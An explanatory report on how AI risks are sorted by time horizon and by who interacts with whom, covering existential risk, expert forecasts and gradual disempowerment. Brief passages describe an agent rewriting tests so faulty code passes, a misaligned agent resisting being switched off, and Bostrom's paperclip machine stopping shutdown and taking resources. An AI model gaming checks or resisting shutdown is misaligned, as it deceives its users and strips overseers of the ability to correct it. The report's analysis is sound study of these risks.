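# AI risks by time horizon and by who interacts with whom, and why the combined picture is hard for the public to grasp

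## Two ways of sorting the risks of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines and software that do things which normally take human intelligence, such as writing a letter, reading an X-ray or planning a route. Its risks range from a wrong answer about a medicine to the end of human control over events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, an online database, lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier classification schemes. One way to sort these risks is by when they arrive. Another is by who acts on whom, which can mean people using AI to act on other people, people and AI systems acting on each other, or AI systems acting on one another.

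### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a dangerous thing, the damage it does, or the chance of that damage. Specialists use separate terms. Harm is the damage itself, such as an injury or a leaked medical record. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. *Name it to tame it*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of a chemical plant. The risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a crowded district, because more people would suffer. Likewise, a chatbot that occasionally invents a drug dose poses a much more serious risk in a hospital than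 in a quiz game.

The OECD's experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on a further distinction, between AI incidents and AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could have led to such harm. "Use" includes a criminal's use of a system that works perfectly, and "one or more" includes harm that several systems cause together, even if none is faulty alone. A register of incidents records only harm that has already happened, so anyone who judges AI risk by counting incidents will miss future harms.

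### AI systems, agents and misalignment

The OECD's *What is AI?* sets out its member countries' negotiated definition of an AI system, revised in 2023: a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. The earlier version specified "human-defined" objectives. The countries removed that phrase because engineers may not know what objective a system has learned from its training data, which is relevant to safety.

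The OECD acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other software. Programs that turn a scanned page into text use standard AI methods, but most people no longer think of them as AI. People answering the same survey question about "AI" may therefore be thinking of quite different systems.

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or code. Some agents hand parts of the task to other agents, so one person's request can lead to several AI systems working on each other's output.

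Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, an agent asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Bengio and colleagues describe two causes of such behaviour. In goal misspecification, the developer sets a target that is only a proxy for the real aim, such as passing tests as a proxy for working software. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. They add that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society at large. These intentions can conflict, for instance when a developer wants a companion chatbot to keep a lonely user talking until three in the morning.

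### Existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) grades risks by scope (from one person to all future generations), severity (from barely noticeable to "crushing") and probability. A risk is existential if it is crushing and affects all, or almost all, later generations. Extinction is the most obvious case, but humanity could also survive and stagnate permanently, for instance under a stable world regime that blocks further technology. It could also reach technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach maturity and then ruin its prospects.

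Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why this risk needs its own category, separate from other very large disasters. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the last two was much bigger than the difference between the first two, because only extinction prevents all later lives. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there would be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶, such lives.

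The argument assumes, as Bostrom openly states, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. A reader who rejects these premises can still think extinction terrible because of the people who would die, but has less reason to see a special gap between the deaths of 99% and 100% of people. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds it "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to. For example, one could judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by how the prospects look at the time. If humanity's chances collapse and it then recovers by luck, the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe only by the second test.

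Bostrom's definition of existential risk contains no date. "Existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, while "long-term" describes what sort of AI would cause it, but newspapers often use the two words interchangeably.

### When, and who acts on whom

In this report, near-term risk comes from AI that exists or that developers are building with known methods, such as a chatbot that wrongly tells someone two medicines are safe to take together. Mid-term risk comes from AI that is more capable or more widely used than today's but short of human-level general ability. For example, a city might use AI to run its water, power and hospital rotas, and a fault could spread before staff who have lost the habit of working by hand can step in. Long-term risk comes from AI with at least human-level general ability, whatever the year. An example is a system that does every job in a ministry as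 well as the civil servants do, and that no minister can overrule any more.

Some authors sort the risks by years instead. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from around 2020, criticized research for clustering at the two ends and urged more work on the period 5 to 15 years ahead. That period has now begun, and more risks count as near-term as a result. The essay treated language models behind fake online personas as a hypothetical. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the use of AI for manipulation was documented, though not yet widespread.

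People who hear "near-term risk" and picture the chatbots of 2020 greatly underestimate current AI systems. As of December 2026, the strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, yet methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

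The second question also has three answers:

- Human-human risk, or misuse, is harm that people do to other people with AI as the tool, as when a fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money.
- Human-AI risk is harm that arises in the dealings between a person or institution and an AI system, as when a man with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice and stays at home because of the answer.
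- AI-AI risk is harm that arises from AI systems interacting with one another, as when the pricing programs of two rival shops react to each other until both shops charge more, though neither owner asked for that.

### What makes a taxonomy good

A taxonomy sorts things into named categories by stated criteria. A good one has categories that do not overlap, leaves nothing out, and helps someone make a decision.

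Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) state the first two requirements exactly in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, where every object takes exactly one value on each dimension. Time and interaction are two dimensions. With three values each, they give nine cells, and every AI risk should fall in exactly one. According to the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), stricter definitions of classification also require dividing by only one criterion at a time. A list such as "deepfakes, near-term risks, extinction" breaks that rule because it mixes a technique, a time and an outcome.

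Actual risks can be hard to sort by who interacts with whom. A hiring program that marks down women, for example, could be classed as human-human or human-AI. The employer meant no harm, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reserves "malicious use" for people who cause harm intentionally. But the employer chose the program, and the women who lose out may never have dealt with it directly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, considers populations of machines and people who must find ways to cooperate. Risks in these mixed groups are even harder to sort, because a failure may pass through several people and machines before anyone gets hurt.

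Classification systems in other fields have the same problems. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied working classification systems and found none that had all three of consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage. They doubted that any could. Their main example, the International Classification of Diseases, mixes at least four principles of division, yet health services around the world rely on it. An imperfect scheme can therefore still be useful, provided its users know where it fails.

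Nickerson and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy is unfinished while any of its categories is empty. This is awkward for the long-term category, which contains nothing that has happened yet. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), which sorts AI risks for European law, includes anticipated risks as well as observed ones, and describes a procedure of collecting known risks, arranging them and then checking for gaps. The long-term category has entries under that approach, but a sceptic who counts only observed harms will still call it empty. Rearranging the categories won't settle that dispute, because it is about evidence.

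Nickerson and colleagues say a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They admit that concision and robustness can conflict, because fewer categories are easier to keep in mind but more categories distinguish things better. In their survey of 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, more than 40% identified no method for arriving at their categories, which suggests that people often choose them casually.

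Shared categories help people set priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which polls experts in repeated rounds, with 272 participants. The study took its definition of each risk from an existing taxonomy, which makes experts less likely to mistake a disagreement about a word for a disagreement about a danger. The categories can still be broad, since the examples of AI misuse for personal advantage include both plagiarism in education and impersonating someone for money.

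### Why a regulator's scheme may fail a newspaper reader

A taxonomy is useful for a purpose, and users have different purposes, so two taxonomies of the same things can differ without either being wrong. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of computer buyers. Those who know the technology want machines sorted by processing power, while those who care about what they can do with a machine want them sorted by how they handle applications.

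Regulators have to decide which companies owe which duties, so they need categories that lawyers can tie to a product and a developer. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for significant risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as lost jobs. They point out the conflict in a note, but someone who meets the term in two newspaper articles won't see that note and may well think it refers to banks. Even the legal definition wouldn't tell this reader whether the risk could affect them, how likely it is, or what they could do about it.

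Bowker and Star hold that every category inevitably favours some point of view and silences another. If they are right, a single scheme for regulators, researchers and the public is a doubtful goal. It would be better to ask what the scheme is supposed to change for each audience.

### Understanding, belief, worry and action

For the public, the answer could be any of four things, and discussions of AI risk run them together all the time.

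| | What it means | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person can explain how the harm would come about | Ask for an explanation, or for a verdict on an unfamiliar case |
| Belief | The person judges the risk to be real, and has some view of its probability and severity | Ask for an estimate |
| Worry | The risk troubles the person | Ask how concerned they are |
| Action | The person does something about it | Record whether they sign a petition, change a setting or alter their vote |

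People can easily understand a risk, believe in it, worry about it or act on it without doing all four. An engineer may be able to explain step by step how a misaligned agent could resist being switched off, yet put the chance of it at one in a thousand. A father may lie awake worrying about AI after watching a film, but be unable to name one way it could hurt his children. A teacher may understand the risk, believe in it and worry about it, but do nothing because she sees nothing that one teacher could do. A pensioner may set up a family password to guard against cloned voices because the bank recommended it, without having any opinion about AI.

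Belief can be divided further, because risk combines likelihood and severity. Two people can both call a catastrophe "a serious risk" when one thinks it likely and the other thinks it very unlikely but unbearable. A poll that records only the word "serious" will count them as agreeing. Action needs similar care, because a person who tells an interviewer that they would support a new law has reported only an intention, and stating an intention takes little effort. An explanation that raises quiz scores has improved understanding but may leave the other three unchanged.

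## What near-term, mid-term and long-term measure

People who write about AI use near-term, mid-term and long-term to describe when something might happen, but also how hard a system would be to build, how sure anyone can be about it, and how much harm it could do. So two people can agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether to call it near-term.

### The scales behind the labels

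Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, lists six dimensions on which AI can be near or far. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, review other researchers' definitions and find four. The lists overlap, but similar terms have different meanings. Baum uses "impact" for the size of the effects, while Prunkl and Whittlestone use "impacts" for when society feels them and call their size "extremity".

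| Baum's dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end | Closest match in Prunkl and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Earliest years | Latest years | Impacts |
| Feasibility | Developers can already build it | Hardest to achieve | None |
| Certainty | Clearly possible | Speculative | Certainty |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable | Capabilities |
| Impact | Mildest effects | Most extreme effects | Extremity |
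| Urgency | Most pressing | Least pressing | None |

The three labels are clear when all six scales agree. For example, a machine far cleverer than any human, built next century by methods nobody has thought of yet, is long-term on every scale. However, six scales with three positions each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Many are unlikely, since more capable AI tends to have larger effects, but plenty of real cases don't fit any one label.

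Even a single scale can be read in more than one way. Baum supposes that mid-term AI affects the society of its own time more than near-term AI does, and that long-term AI has a larger effect still. Someone who thinks that only people alive today matter morally, or who discounts future harms as economists often do, might rank near-term AI first. Near-term AI also has a larger effect if its later consequences are counted. For example, if a credit-scoring program keeps a family from buying a home in 2026, the grandchildren may still be poorer for it.

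Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers overlook such cases. Their chart plots the capability of the AI against the timing of its effects, and they place most of their own work in the region where fairly ordinary AI has lasting effects. They ask, for example, whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible. They treat certainty and extremity as reasons people have for choosing one problem over another, rather than as axes of the chart.

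They also found definitions that switch scales partway through. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI.

### Presentists and futurists

The labels also became the names of two camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls them presentists, who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who want it on AI that could transform the world. Baum says this is a generalisation, because some experts want both.

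Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level fairly soon. When that didn't happen, most of the field turned to programs for particular jobs, and many researchers came to think that talking about human-level AI would hurt their reputations. In the 2010s deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made AI much more useful and the old predictions more plausible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought those predictions to a wide audience. A backlash followed, and in a 2016 newspaper article Kate Crawford of Microsoft called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination already built into working systems.

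Some futurists want to build a general intelligence because it is a great intellectual challenge. Others start from Bostrom's premise that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality motivates both people who oppose racial bias in AI and futurists who set that bias aside as a comparatively small problem. Presentists usually prefer problems they can observe and test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars".

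So presentists mostly argue from feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists argue from capability and impact, which makes it easy for them to talk past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni played down superintelligence because experts thought it unlikely within 25 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that an event more than 25 years away can still deserve attention. As Prunkl and Whittlestone point out, Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close. It was about the size of the danger, so Etzioni's point about timing, though a good one, didn't answer it.

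### Two definitions on two scales

Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment without a major breakthrough. Long-term AI is defined by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls in between. Baum admits that words like "clear" and "major" are vague, so the boundary between near-term and mid-term AI is gradual and depends on how clear the path is.

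These definitions fit the way the two camps talk, which is a good reason to use them, but one system could meet both. If a company had a clear engineering path to human-level AI, that system would be near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability. The categories would then overlap, which they should not. The mid term would also be almost empty, because few systems would be both beyond known methods and below human level.

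Baum discusses two cases in which the definitions don't match calendar time. One is the B-52H bomber, which the US Air Force has flown since the 1960s and plans to keep flying through the 2050s. Suppose engineers fit it with present-day AI for targeting and nobody replaces the software. This is plausible, since a 2016 report found some US nuclear weapon systems still using 1970s-type floppy disks. The bomber's AI would be near-term by feasibility, certainty and capability, but it would still be in use long after Etzioni's 25 years. An official who assumed that near-term AI would soon be out of use could leave a fault in it uncorrected for three decades.

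The other case is human-level AI that arrives within a few years. It would be long-term by capability and impact, but near-term by chronology and probably by urgency. Baum recognized this possibility in 2020, when AI researchers in surveys gave dates spread over many decades, some quite early. A minister who gave "long-term AI" low priority because of its name could neglect an urgent problem.

### The middle and the "dead zone"

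*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), from a group at the UCLA law school, proposes a different test for the mid term. It notes that current AI is mostly used in decisions that somebody already makes, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a court's ruling or a company's choice of supplier. In the mid term, people apply AI on a much greater scale, and its effects change in kind. AI might take over so much of an existing job that the people officially in charge lose their power. It might steer outcomes that no single person now controls, such as prices across a market, or do things that nobody does at present. Throughout this period, people still develop and deploy the AI, and to a substantial degree they control it.

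Parson and colleagues' definition depends on scale and control. Baum objects to both parts, because AI was arguably already in large-scale use by 2019 and long-term AI would not necessarily escape control. If a ministry ran on obedient human-level AI, Baum's definition would class it as long-term AI because of what it can do, but Parson and colleagues could still call it mid-term because the minister can overrule it.

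Baum's main reason for studying the middle was to find common ground between the camps. The "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that there is some intermediate period that matters from both points of view. Autonomous weapons are an example. Presentists already care whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, and mid-term AI might be able to. Futurists have their own reason to care, because an arms race in such weapons could shape how countries build human-level AI. (Whether present harms actually lead to later catastrophes is a separate question.)

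The mid term could also be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too minor to interest futurists. Baum thinks a long mid term makes this more likely. If human-level AI were 500 years away, for instance, few presentists would care about the centuries in between. The hypothesis is strongest for things that last, such as governance institutions. These can outlive the conditions that produced them, as the permanent membership of the UN Security Council shows, so rules written for today's AI may still apply when human-level AI arrives. Baum found the evidence unclear on whether AI projects would cooperate with one another. Baum inferred what each camp should care about from its values and did not ask any presentists or futurists.

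Baum left open whether research towards human-level AI would make money along the way, which would give companies a strong reason to resist limits on it. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. This partly answers Baum's question. Revenue isn't profit, but it gives both camps a reason to watch the same companies. A dead zone lasting decades looks less likely than it did in 2020, and the mid term is now more likely to be too short for anyone to prepare in.

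### Where the boundaries stand in December 2026

Something classed as long-term can quickly become near-term, as happened in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. OpenAI's AI solved the first, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026.

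On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

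Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. Capability advanced a lot in under two years while economic impact hardly changed, so a single label for both was bound to mislead.

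By Baum's main definition, the long term hasn't begun, because that definition requires general ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Baum also considered a looser definition, under which AI is long-term if it reaches major intellectual milestones or has transformative effects. The Riemann proof is a major intellectual milestone, so the long term has begun by that definition. Baum decided against the looser definition partly because the systems of 2020 arguably already met it.

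Forecasts of when AI will reach human level depend just as heavily on definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with human-level general ability, was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

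The question was very specific. Panellists had to say when more than half of their own panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each of those occupations.
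- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system would fail this test if it were only as good as an average professional, if a company kept it for its own use, or if it cost ten times as much as the lawyers it replaced. The last two systems could still be dangerous. By this definition, "AGI" could therefore arrive some years after the first long-term risks.

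The medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that headlines can easily omit. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which makes AGI by 2050 a little less likely than not. But the experts answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

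The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up engineers. In mid-2026 the group's Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast. Kokotajlo expected the speed-up beyond normal pace to double every five months and put the milestone at 20 times normal speed. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and put the milestone in spring 2028.

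This forecast covers only one occupation, so it doesn't directly contradict the panel's date of 2050. The group also assumes that AI progresses as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. One shaky input is Kokotajlo's estimate of a doubling every five months, which draws partly on surveys in which Anthropic staff judged how much AI helped them. The group thinks those staff probably overestimate the help.

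Individual forecasters also revise their timelines in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), members of the group moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. If "long-term" meant "more than ten years away", some risks would change category whenever a forecaster published an update.

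### Mass job loss, scored twice

Writers have long disagreed about whether to class AI taking over most paid work as a near-term, mid-term or long-term risk. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job loss as a long-term issue, separately from superintelligence. The same year, Parson and colleagues called the loss of livelihoods both an immediate concern and a larger future one. The table scores the risk on Baum's six dimensions, first as it looked in 2020 and then as it looks now. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step.

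| Dimension | In 2020 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Long: most estimates for human-level AI were decades away | Disputed: around 2028 for programmers in one forecast, around 2050 for all office work in another |
| Feasibility | Long: most jobs were beyond known methods | Near for much programming, mid for most other office work |
| Certainty | Long: largely speculation | Mid: the skills are visible, but large job losses are not |
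| Capability | Long: replacing nearly everyone might take human-level general AI | Long: it still might |
| Impact | Long: extreme | Long: extreme |
| Urgency | Mid: some displacement, with time to plan | Near: new tax and training systems take years to set up |

In 2020, calling mass job loss a long-term risk was not very misleading. By December 2026, its scores include near-term, mid-term and long-term. The capability and impact rows are unchanged because they describe what the risk would require and how it would affect people. The other four rows have changed because AI improved and people learned more about it.

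Presentists and futurists could both use this table to defend their old positions, presentists because the feared job losses still haven't happened, and futurists because AI has become capable much faster than most experts expected. Both points are true, but neither settles what a government should do about a risk that would be very serious and might arrive before a new training system was ready.

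### Whether to keep the terms

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) thinks it is time to drop these terms. He recalls that as late as 2021, forecasters usually expected the critical breakthrough to be decades away. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median estimate of about 30 years. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, especially around San Francisco. He argues that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion".

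How far this is true depends on which experts one believes. A median of 2050 is still long-term in the ordinary sense, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much broader group than the people around the AI companies. But experts have recently underestimated progress in mathematics and coding by a wide margin, which is a reason to distrust the later dates. Their forecasts for jobs and growth were about right, and the institute's milestone is partly economic because it includes a price, so their record doesn't show that 2050 is too late. Häggström's objection still holds as long as the early dates might be correct, because "long-term" implies that there is plenty of time, and experts disagree about that.

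Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend a milder remedy. They think it is useful to acknowledge that researchers have different priorities, and they ask people who use the terms to say whether they mean the AI's capability or the timing of its effects. They also want researchers to state the beliefs behind their priorities, such as how fast they expect AI to improve. Keeping the terms is practical because readers would struggle to follow years of research and policy writing without knowing them, and the obvious replacements aren't much clearer. "AGI risk" doesn't suggest a date, but the Forecasting Research Institute needed a long list of conditions to define AGI.

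As with "systemic risk", though, a definition in a paper or a law doesn't help people who see only the headline. Someone who reads that an expert is worried about "long-term AI risk" will assume the danger is far off, whatever the expert meant. For that reader it is better to name the kind of AI and give the date separately, for example "risks from human-level AI, which some forecasters expect within a few years and others around 2050". This phrase is longer, but it shows that the date is in dispute.

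## Whether present harms and long-term catastrophe are separate problems

Presentists and futurists often assume that present harms and long-term catastrophe are separate risks. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI systems. He said hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects this division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that ordinary harms such as fraud, surveillance and lost jobs could add up to an existential catastrophe, even without superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at almost everything).

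### One blow or many smaller ones

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive" for the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects for good. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without hostility toward people, the machine has reasons to stop them from switching it off and to take the resources they live on. The example depends on the claims that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

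In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does not. Her argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage, for example by spreading false news or destabilising a market.
2. The damage spreads, because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another.
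3. The harms make each other worse. For example, a government watches its citizens, they resist, and it responds by watching them more closely.
4. Each round of damage leaves society less able to correct itself.
5. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse with no recovery.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Democracies and dictatorships both keep their citizens under constant surveillance, and criminals steal people's identities through their fridges and mirrors.

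Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of this requires superintelligence. The AI in the story is mostly near-term or mid-term, yet the result could be existential.

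### How well the argument holds up

Financial crises are the best evidence that harms can compound, and Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, treats them as the model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point.

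But banks owe each other money, so it is easy to see how one failure causes the next. The links in Kasirzadeh's scenario are looser, and it is much less clear how, for example, unfair police profiling would make a power cut worse. Some harms may even partly offset each other. People who no longer trust any video are harder to fool with a fake, although they may also dismiss a genuine recording. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these interactions, test the models against historical data and find the thresholds.

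A bigger problem for the argument is that societies may recover from harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting success. But the European Union's stronger protections for workers may help it absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

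The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's chart of an accumulative catastrophe zigzags to allow for partial recoveries. But she doesn't explain why the recoveries would be too small to offset the damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and each disruption removes 10. If it regains 10 before the next disruption, the damage never accumulates. If it regains only 8, it loses 2 points per round and reaches zero at the 46th disruption. The argument depends on the gap between damage and recovery, and nobody has measured either. Past recoveries are also weak evidence. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since having escaped earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape this one.

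A global collapse would be existential only if the loss were permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more closely connected, as the rapid worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. That is good evidence that a crisis can reach everyone quickly, but not that survivors could never rebuild. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't necessarily existential. This version is easier to defend and would still justify a great deal of prevention, since a decade of war and blackouts would be terrible even if humanity eventually recovered.

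### Present-day AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that present and near-future AI may be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between major powers. Humanity could survive the war, but it might push governments to develop or use even deadlier weapons.

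Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from existing AI to catastrophe:

- Competition over AI increases tension between nuclear-armed states. It also tempts governments and companies to neglect safety as they build more advanced systems.
- The programs that choose what people see on social media spread falsehoods, so fewer people follow health advice in a pandemic or agree on what to do about the climate.
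- AI surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

They found no specific way for AI to cause natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, though a badly governed world would cope worse with those too.

Unlike Kasirzadeh's, their argument doesn't require many harms to add up to a collapse. A single link is enough, because the catastrophe usually comes from another source, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. Some of the links are familiar from experience, including the false claims about vaccines that circulated during COVID-19. But they don't estimate how strong any link is. AI might raise the chance of nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points, and a government would respond very differently to the two. They also leave aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so the net effect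 is unknown.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that may involve no shock. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

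If AI does nearly all of this work, institutions will have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Replacing soldiers with automated weapons may also remove the possibility that troops refuse to fire on a crowd.

This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the government for that income while it no longer relies on their work or taxes.

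In "relative" disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps even rich, but lose their say over society's direction. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment would clearly be existential if it were permanent, but whether the relative form would be is more debatable. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, while someone who cares mainly about living standards might not call it a catastrophe.

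This argument explains better than Kasirzadeh's why a society might fail to recover, since people would no longer have the bargaining power that strikes, taxes and military service once gave them. Jedlička doubts that people would wait passively until they lost that power, or that every country would reach that point. Competition between countries partly answers this objection, because countries that resisted could end up weaker than those that didn't. However, the argument depends on AI outcompeting people at almost everything, which Kasirzadeh's does not.

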